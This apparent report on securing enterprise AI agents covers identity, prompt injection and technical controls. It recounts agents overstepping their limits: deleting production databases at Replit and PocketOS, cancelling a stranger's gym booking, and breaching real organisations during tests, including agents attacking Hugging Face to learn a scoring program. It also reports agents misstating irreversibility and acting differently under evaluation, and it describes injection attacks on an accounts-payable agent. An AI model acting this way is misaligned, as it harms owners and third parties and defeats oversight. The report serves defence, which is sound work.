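Experts disagree over how much new identity technology agents need. *Overlaying Governance* argues that OAuth was never designed to efficiently handle agents delegating to other agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft with authors from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, applies workload identity and OAuth to agents without defining new protocols. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research, recommends that agents have their own identities and access rules that adapt while they run, but in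 line with existing standards.

Existing standards already cover an agent that acts for one user at one service, and most of the open work concerns chains of agents and changing tasks. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. This makes a common approach more likely, but the draft is still some way from a finished standard. A company that buys now should prefer products built on OAuth and workload identities, because proprietary schemes will probably be harder to connect later.

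None of this helps with agents the company doesn't know about. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to an approved role. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and the company should regularly compare it with the agents actually running. It would also be sensible to record each agent's owner, purpose and accounts there, and to consider removing entries that have no owner.

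Forgotten agents are a risk because people can still run them. AppOmni found that a ServiceNow agent could run as long as it was active and the caller had the necessary permissions, even if nobody had deployed it to a chat channel. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower can require an administrator's approval for new agents and lists those that nobody has used for more than 90 days. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, gives agents identities in the directory that companies already use for their employees.

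Such products mainly cover agents built or registered on the vendor's platform. They may miss an open-source agent that an employee runs on a laptop under their own login. The agent's requests appear to come from the employee, so the company has to look for other signs, such as the software on the laptop or requests made faster than a person could make them.

### Manipulating a correctly identified agent

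Suppose the accounts-payable agent has all the controls described here: its own workload identity, an entry in the registry, short-lived tokens that name both the agent and the employee, and a check at every call. An attacker uses the supplier's hacked mailbox to send an invoice for goods that never arrived, with a hidden instruction to skip the delivery check. If the agent follows the instruction, the accounting system receives a request from the right agent, on behalf of a real employee, for a payment within the limits. The request passes every identity check even though the company doesn't owe the money.

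The log will be accurate, but it may mislead an investigator who looks only at the names. The employee assigned the task and did nothing wrong. The agent queued the payment after reading a certain email, and an ordinary access log doesn't record that decisive fact. A company that tracks where the agent's input came from can also use that information to prevent such incidents. For example, if the agent read outside email during a run, the accounting system could hold any payment from that run until a clerk confirms the delivery.

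In a message to the IETF working group's mailing list, Bu (2026) suggests containing a manipulated model by separating the part of an agent that plans in natural language from the component that uses the credentials. That component would enforce its own, narrower rules even if prompt injection manipulated the planner. It could block changes to a supplier's bank details, for example, but it would still queue the payment for the missing goods unless its rules also required proof of delivery.

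## Actions that nobody authorised

An agent can pass every identity check and still do something that nobody with the authority to decide asked for. An attacker caused the accounts-payable agent to pay for goods that never arrived, but much of the damage that agents have done to companies involved no attacker. For example, an agent deleted a database while carrying out a routine task.

### Four causes

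| Cause | Example with the accounts-payable agent | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's instruction | A hidden sentence in an invoice leads it to change a supplier's bank details | Text from outside, in the agent's input, that describes the action |
| A misread request | Asked to "clean up duplicate suppliers", it merges two companies that share a name | A request that a reader could take the way the agent did |
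| A harmful shortcut to a legitimate goal | Told to clear all unmatched invoices by Friday, it records deliveries as received so that the invoices match | A goal that the action achieved in a way its owner would have rejected |
| Permissions wider than anyone intended | It deletes supplier records through an account meant only for reading them | Rights on the account that its owner can't explain |

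The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term "specification gaming" for a harmful shortcut in which an agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. Unlike with a misread request, better wording may not help. For example, an employee who asks an agent to clear unmatched invoices may say exactly what they want but not think to forbid creating false delivery records.

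Excessive permissions cause harm only when an attack, a misunderstanding or a shortcut leads the agent to use them. Most serious incidents therefore have at least two causes, and a software vendor and its customer can each correctly blame a different one, as in several of the disputes described below.

### Permitted by the system, authorised by a person

In an example from the Five Eyes agencies, a patching agent with broad write access across the file system deletes the firewall logs when an insider asks it to. The operating system checks only whether the agent's account may change those files, not whether the insider may.

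Somebody in IT authorised the agent to install patches, which meant replacing program files to close security holes. The permission recorded in the system specifies only an account, a kind of operation and a set of files, and leaves out the purpose. In this case it let the agent write anywhere, so it also allowed the agent to delete the firewall logs, which nobody had authorised.

Human administrators can also usually delete far more than their job requires. Companies have accepted this risk because administrators know that firewall logs are evidence and that they could be fired for deleting them. An agent may have processed a lot of text about firewall logs and still delete them if its input contains an instruction to do so.

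Narrower permissions would have saved the logs, since a patching agent doesn't need to write to them. But they can't prevent every unauthorised action. An agent that pays suppliers needs the right to make payments, and it can use that same right to pay the wrong supplier.

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows how hard it is for a filter to tell the two apart. The paper's filter checks each action with fixed rules and then with a language model. It blocked all 176 test scenarios in which an agent helps with something plainly criminal, such as harassment or cybercrime. But it blocked only 4 of 27 harmful tasks from AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used, in which the harm consists of ordinary-looking transfers, emails and file operations.

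A filter can't distinguish a transfer to a thief from any other transfer without information about whom the user meant to pay. Zhang and Jiang estimate that a filter that takes the user's goal into account could block 40% to 60% of these tasks, but adding the goal as text was not enough in their experiment. The sample is small and the filter is their own. A general language model without the filter's special rules stopped 59.3% of the same tasks, so part of the filter's failure came from those rules, which were written for a different kind of harm.

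### How the harm changes from chatbot to agent

A chatbot can do damage only through people who believe it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

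In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another.

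Zhang and Jiang list the case as "unauthorized autonomy" and write that the chatbot committed the airline to refund terms. The tribunal, however, didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the company carelessly made a false statement and the customer lost money by relying on it. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but a company that lets a chatbot answer customers should still expect to be held responsible for what the chatbot tells them. The chatbot had no access to the refund system, so the error led to one customer's claim, which an employee could review before the airline paid anything.

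A copilot's bad suggestion does harm only if a person accepts it, but that person works inside the company and has access rights of their own. An agent at Meta caused harm in the same way in March 2026. It posted on an internal forum without authorisation, and according to Zhang and Jiang, operational data was exposed for two hours. TechCrunch reported at the time that the post contained bad technical advice, and that an employee who followed it opened the data to colleagues who had no right to see it. The employee probably followed the advice because it looked competent.

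With an agent, an error takes effect as soon as the tool call goes through, and the agent then treats the result as fact. Suppose an accounts-payable agent merges two suppliers that share a name. It moves both suppliers' open invoices to the surviving record, and Thursday's payment run sends all the money to one bank account. The agent then emails both suppliers to confirm. By then, an employee has to reverse the merger, the reassigned invoices, the payments and the emails, and the separate records that would have shown the mistake no longer exist.

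Such errors are more likely in longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so the chance that an error remains may be lower, but a correction comes too late if the wrong step was a deletion or a payment.

### The deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

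In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with the coding platform Replit's agent. According to the podcast Smashing Security, the agent had permission to read, write and run code. Lemkin wrote on X that he had declared a freeze on all changes and that the agent deleted the production database anyway. This happened nine days into the project, according to the podcast. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

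The agent told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback function. If he had believed the agent, he might have started to rebuild the database by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute what had happened and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change code. Until then, the freeze had existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from writing to the live data.

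On 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match, looked for another, and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete the storage volume containing the database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

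Somebody at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, so this one could also delete volumes, which Crane says he didn't know. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest remaining backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

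Crane wrote his post before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). So the incident caused several days of disruption and manual work, rather than the permanent loss that the early headlines suggested.

He blames both vendors, Cursor for safeguards that failed and Railway for deleting production data without asking for confirmation. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied that the request carried valid credentials and that Railway's interface treated it like any other command. Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab's account. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes the documentation's warning that such deletions are permanent and explains that the 48-hour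 recovery period covered only deletions made through the website's dashboard.

A company that offers an undo button to people but not to programs gives the riskier route less protection. Railway evidently agreed, since its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces a 48-hour recovery period for deletions by either. PocketOS also made mistakes, leaving a long-lived token in a file and keeping no recent backup elsewhere. The customer in the support thread had received a much less hopeful answer than PocketOS eventually did, so other companies shouldn't count on the provider to rescue them.

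Press coverage emphasised the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it said it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The confession adds little reliable evidence about why the agent deleted the volume, although Crane treats it as testimony. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model writes a plausible explanation from the text available to it, including the record of its actions and the user's angry question. That record shows that the agent deleted the volume without checking. The agent also confessed to breaking a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, although it hadn't used git for the deletion.

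The known facts suggest that the agent took a harmful shortcut to get past a credential problem, and that a token with far too many permissions made this possible. If the agent did assume that the deletion would affect only the staging copy, it also misjudged what it was deleting.

### Who or what gets the blame

In December 2025, a service that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to analyse their cloud costs went down for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro had decided to delete the environment and recreate it. Amazon disputes the newspaper's account of the cause.

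In a published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error. It said that an engineer's role had wider permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected no other service and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for permission by default before it acts, and that the company had since begun requiring peer review for access to production systems.

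The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and if the Financial Times is right, Kiro then chose to carry it out. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might well have looked for a less drastic repair first. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. Nobody outside the company has published the logs of what the engineers asked for.

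The cause is even less clear in a case from October 2026. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent deleted the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor". Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not rule out that AI played a part.

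Nobody disputes the damage. The backup system also failed, and Mastiff has to re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage. The broadcast has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. Unless TV4 publishes its findings, the case is better evidence for keeping tested backups than for any claim about agents. Even if an agent caused the damage, giving it write access to the only finished copy would have been a human mistake.

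In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes, then went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, which he later recovered from Dropbox. This appears to have been a simple mistake, with no attacker involved and no obvious shortcut taken by the agent. However, the agent was able to delete files unrelated to the page numbering.

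These cases became public because somebody complained or a journalist found out, so we can't tell from them how often agents do damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security firm Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. The Russian news agency RIAMO gives more of the figures in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Cyera went through 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It recorded actual damage in 137 cases, and in 65 of these the agent had deleted data.

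In almost all the cases Cyera collected, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask before running dangerous commands. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such incidents. Deletions are also probably overrepresented, because a missing database is easy to notice, while an agent that makes one duplicate payment a month may never appear in the collection.

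### The gym booking

An agent can also take actions that nobody authorised if another organisation's software does not block them. On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his assistant, OpenClaw running on a Claude model, to book him into a popular gym class. It was able to book classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed because the gym enforced the limit only on its website and not in the underlying system.

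Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes the agent's message that it had "tested" this and that Andrew was now third. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says he took first place, which doesn't match the quotation. Andrew asked the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't.

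According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking software never checked whether a booking belonged to the person cancelling it. The software therefore allowed the cancellation, but the gym hadn't authorised it, and Andrew couldn't have, because the place wasn't his to give up. If he had confirmed the cancellation, it would have been deliberate but still unauthorised.

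The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the case as specification gaming and pointed out that the user hadn't explicitly approved the action and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The agency relied on the ABC's report and doesn't claim to have investigated. Some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. The published messages make it credible, though the gym doesn't seem to have confirmed it.

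An employee's agent may do something similar on a supplier's or customer's system, where the employer's permission settings have no effect. It is unclear under Australian law who would be responsible. According to IBTimes UK, the relevant criminal offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked about a place in a class. Civil claims may be easier to bring. Companies that run online services also have to expect agents like Andrew's. A limit that exists only on the web page used to stop most customers, who lacked the skill or patience to get around it, but an agent may bypass it while making an ordinary booking.

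### Test agents that reached real organisations

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discussed the gym booking alongside a series of more serious disclosures that summer. While AI developers were testing how well their agents could attack computer systems, several agents ended up inside the systems of organisations that weren't part of any test.

The largest incident was an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* reports that Hugging Face itself spotted the intrusion and recognised that an autonomous agent system was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

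METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. If METR is right, the agents took a harmful shortcut on a very large scale, attacking another company's systems to get a high score.

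Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, some as early as April. Code from one of them, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration error gave the model internet access. Andrew Kay of the security firm Illumio told Information Age that such disclosures were necessary but also "highly effective hype marketing", because they advertise how capable the models are.

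The UK AI Security Institute tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, as Business Standard reported in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026). That is 8% of runs, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. Since there were 19 actions in only 10 runs, at least some agents overstepped more than once in the same run.

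A company can't use the 8% to forecast how its invoice or calendar agent will behave. In a test of hacking ability, the agent's task is to break into something, and testers often switch off safeguards to measure the most the model can do. The agent may also assume that every machine it can reach is part of the test. Breaking into a real company for that reason would be a serious mistake, but it wouldn't show that the same model would attack a supplier while processing invoices. The published reports of break-ins also don't give the total number of test runs, so nobody outside the developers can calculate a rate.

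Tests can also make agents look safer than they are. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Tests may miss rare failures too, because a laboratory repeats a test far fewer times than a company runs its agents. An agent that handles 200 invoices a day and takes an unauthorised action on one in 1,000 would do so about once a week.

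The finding that applies best to other companies is that an agent's environment may be less isolated than its developers believe. OpenAI believed that its agents couldn't communicate with one another, and Anthropic and Meta believed that their tests were closed off from the internet. All three were wrong, although they employ specialists and knew that they were testing dangerous abilities. An ordinary company has less reason to trust the words "no internet access" or "test data only" in a design document until somebody has tried to get past those restrictions.

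## Limiting what an agent can do

Suppose the hidden sentence in the supplier's email works, and the model behind the accounts-payable agent writes a tool call that would pay 18,400 euros to the thief. The call is only text until the scaffolding carries it out, so no money has moved yet. The company can limit what happens next with a short list of tools, narrow permissions, a rule check outside the model, human approval, a sandbox, and a record that lets someone undo the action.

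### One payment, six controls

The scaffolding can run only the tools it has. If a payment tool has a field for the account number, the model can enter any account. If the tool accepts only an invoice number and looks up the account in the supplier records, the model can't enter the thief's number. If the agent also has no tool for changing supplier records, the hidden sentence can't redirect the payment. The model can still pay the wrong invoice, or one for goods that never arrived. The protection also fails if the agent has a command line, because the agent can then do whatever its credentials allow.

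Permissions apply whichever route a request takes. If the agent's account or delegated token is limited to payments of 20,000 euros, the accounting system refuses a larger payment even if the agent sends it from a script. Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the rights its job needs, is hard to apply because companies seldom know beforehand which rights those are. One workable method is to start the agent with read access only, log every refusal during a trial, and add a right when someone can name the task that requires it.

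The 18,400 euros are within the limit, so the next control has to examine the payment itself. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends a gateway between agents and their tools that can inspect each call's parameters. For this agent, the gateway's rules might hold any payment that differs from the purchase order, goes to a supplier with new bank details, or has no matching delivery. The delivery rule stops payment of the invoice for goods that never arrived, provided the agent can't write delivery records itself. A false payment still gets through if it matches all the records or is wrong in a way that no rule covers.

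A clerk then decides whether to approve the payments that the rules have held. Unlike the software, the clerk can phone the supplier on a known number and ask about the new account. But a tired or rushed clerk may approve a payment without checking it.

If the injection makes the agent run a program, the sandbox prevents that program from reading passwords elsewhere on the machine or contacting an unapproved address. AWS runs each agent in a small virtual machine for this reason. The sandbox does little to stop the payment itself, because the company has deliberately left the agent connected to the accounting system.

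Data can still leave through approved connections, as it did in the tests of NemoClaw. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that network rules can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved service but not from sending too much information to an approved one. They propose a checkpoint beside each agent to allow, redact or deny every outgoing message, or ask a person to decide, but they have not tested the design.

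If the earlier controls fail, the company has to undo the payment. If payments are held in a queue until four in the afternoon, the clerk has a few hours to cancel before any money leaves. After that, the company depends on the recipient's bank. For changes to data, *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes saving the previous state before every destructive action, so that the old bank details survive a change. The saved copies have to be out of reach of the agent's credentials, unlike PocketOS's backups. AWS recommends protecting logs from agents in the same way. Saved copies and logs cannot undo the disclosure of an emailed contract, so only the earlier controls help against disclosure.

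### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

A company could instead write most of these rules into the agent's standing instructions, for example "Never pay a supplier whose bank details have changed in the last 30 days." This takes a minute and needs no programming, but the rule is then part of the same input as the supplier's email, and an injection may override it. Software outside the model checks the rule by comparing two dates and doesn't use the email's wording, so an injection can't change the result unless it can change the dates.

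Rules in the prompt also fail without an attacker, as Jason Lemkin found when Replit's agent ignored his code freeze. A model may still take an action that it correctly judges to be harmful. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers through the screen, asked models whether to stop at a harmful step and compared their answers with what they did during the task. Models that had answered "stop" still took the step in 16% to 68% of runs. The rate was 62% or more for models that didn't reason first and 48% or less for those that did. Models went ahead far more often where they had answered "proceed", so their judgement had some value. But a company gets more from that judgement if a separate program asks for it and can block the action.

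Fokou tested such a separation by sending 280 attacks directly to the software that checks and executes tool calls, without a model, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. With default settings, the software blocked all but three of the attacks (98.9%) and raised no false alarms. With the strictest settings, it blocked them all. Rules in a prompt would have stopped none, because there was no model to follow them. Fokou designed both the system and the test, so the 98.9% is weak evidence of how well the system would block other people's attacks.

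Fixed rules work best on values that software can compare exactly, such as amounts, dates and addresses, but they can't determine whether an email to a customer promises too much. Fokou's system therefore applies fixed rules first, then a classifier, and uses a language model only for the remaining cases. The language model has some of the same weaknesses as the model it checks, so it is better used to block additional actions than to override a fixed rule.

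### CaMeL: planning before reading

A rule check examines a tool call after the model has written it. Other designs keep hostile text away from the model that does the planning. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, a privileged one that plans but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined one that reads such text but has no tools. CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the method and test it further. Applied to the invoice, it would work roughly like this:

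1. The planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program.
2. The program fetches the email and stores it in a variable, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number and the amount.
4. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the company's policies.

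The program might look like this:

```
email   = read_email(message_id)
invoice = extract(email, "order number and amount")
order   = find_purchase_order(invoice.order_number)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    queue_payment(order.supplier_account, invoice.amount)
else:
    ask_clerk(invoice)
```

The hidden sentence can make the quarantined model return a false amount, and the program then asks the clerk. But the sentence can't add a line to the program, so the agent never changes the bank details or attaches the contract. The account number comes from the company's own records, and a policy can require this. An attacker can still influence which planned branch the program takes. An invoice for goods that never arrived would go through if the amount matched, because this program doesn't check for a delivery.

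Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, with no policies switched on. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Older models benefited most. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but only from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might. CaMeL therefore added little protection for recent models in this test, but its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

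On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to choose the steps before it received any data. An ordinary agent that finds an invoice split over two purchase orders can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, so somebody has to document every tool.

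*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Some of the tasks raise a problem that separating planning from reading cannot solve. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the file determines the payee and the amount. A strict policy would refuse to pay a payee named only in the file, and a lax one would pay whoever the file names.

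CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't carry over when one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent fetched the data, and a second, coordinating agent put the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The instruction never reached the planning models in the first two agents. But the third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the instruction reached its planning model, and the agent also emailed the data to an outside address.

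The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness affects any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this remedy, no attack in the test succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The protection depends on the interpreter tracking how untrusted data influences other values, and this tracking needs further work because it still misses some indirect influences. For example, the interpreter may still treat a value as trusted when an untrusted condition decided whether the program changed it.

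### What reviewers approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users evidently look at plans more critically than at individual requests. The high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

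Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, the classifier that checks an agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

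Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace most permission requests with auto mode. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so an accountant approving real payments may well be more careful. The drop during the session is harder to dismiss. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which analyses 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people, also found rising approval and declining scrutiny. Some of the rise in approval could be justified if the code improved or reviewers learned which agents to trust.

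Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any command in the script to run.

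Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions approved each day is

200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.5) = 1

If the reviewer caught 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 1.7 would be approved each day. Better training for reviewers might help, but sending them fewer requests should help more. If software settles 190 of the requests and passes on ten, including both harmful ones, the reviewer has time to compare each with the purchase order. A reviewer who then caught 90% of the harmful requests would approve one every five days.

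AWS reserves human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as payments, changes to valuable production data, and sending sensitive information outside the company. When people have to approve everything, AWS argues, they approve by reflex and take on liability for decisions they had no real chance to make well. Someone still has to decide which actions are serious. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged 125 actions by coding agents and agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A written list of the actions and amounts that need approval avoids repeating this debate for every request.

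AWS also suggests recording what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened next. If the record is good, the company can replace prior approval with later checks for that kind of operation, and restore prior approval if problems appear. But a reviewer who approves nearly everything also produces a record of near-perfect agreement with the agent. Before relaxing a control because of such a record, a company should check the outcomes or add a few harmless test requests that the reviewer should reject.

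### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Even a careful reviewer can approve the wrong action if an earlier step is what makes it wrong. Suppose an agent may read the customer list, write summaries and email an approved marketing agency. It reads the list, summarises the largest customers and their orders, and emails the summary to the agency. Every step is permitted, but confidential customer data has left the company.

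*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied how much information each group saw.

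| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

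Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the facts at all. Also stating the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but each group had only 20 people, so the difference from the plain log could be chance. Stating the consequence made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of several steps. Half the requests these volunteers saw were harmful, so reviewers who see one harmful request in a hundred would probably miss a larger share of them.

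Software could check the sequence instead, but Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy software usually checks each request separately. Tallam proposes rules that depend on earlier actions in the session. For example, a rule could bar an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the session. This would block the email to the marketing agency, but also a harmless reply to a supplier in the same session.

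Tracking the data itself is more precise. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the origins of every file the agent creates. If the agent makes a new file from several inputs, the file inherits the origins of all of them:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)

The summary of the customer list therefore still counts as customer data, however the model words it. Before each important action, the monitor compares the origins with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unclear because the record is incomplete. In the tests, the software blocked both violations and unclear cases. For one agent, this reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with attacks, while completed tasks in 120 harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. A second agent gave similar results. Both agents used small open models, and the test set had only 24 attack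 scenarios.

The monitor depends on a complete record. When some events were missing, it detected 64% of the violations that involved earlier steps, compared with 86% with a complete record. The agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks because the monitor also blocked unclear cases. If one agent saves customer data to its memory and another sends it out the next day, the record of where the data came from has to stay attached to the data.

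Cautious tracking also labels too much. A report that contains only the number of customers in Spain gets the same origin labels as a list of their names. Someone has to decide when a result is harmless enough to lose its labels, and if the agent can decide this, so can an attacker who controls the agent.

Tallam lists six alternatives to blocking a call: pausing, asking a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the call, postponing it, and undoing an earlier action. Changing the call would suit the marketing agency, since the software could remove the customers' names and send only the totals. Tallam has measured the part of the system that makes decisions, but has not yet tested the whole design with working agents.

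### What the limits cost

Tighter limits remove some of the independence that companies buy agents for. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users can't start a large task and walk away when an agent needs approval for every command and file change. If a reviewer spent 33 seconds on each request, the median for the most informative screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, 200 requests a day would take 1 hour and 50 minutes. If CaMeL lowered an invoice agent's score by 13.4 points, as it did for the strongest models in the maintenance test, about 27 of 200 invoices a day would go back to a person.

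Short tool lists can lower an agent's completion rate even more. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks on three business platforms. With lists of ready-made tools, the agents completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, depending on the model. With a command line and direct access to the platforms, they completed 73% to 79%. One agent, told to order an iPad, found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing the order, so it opened a support ticket.

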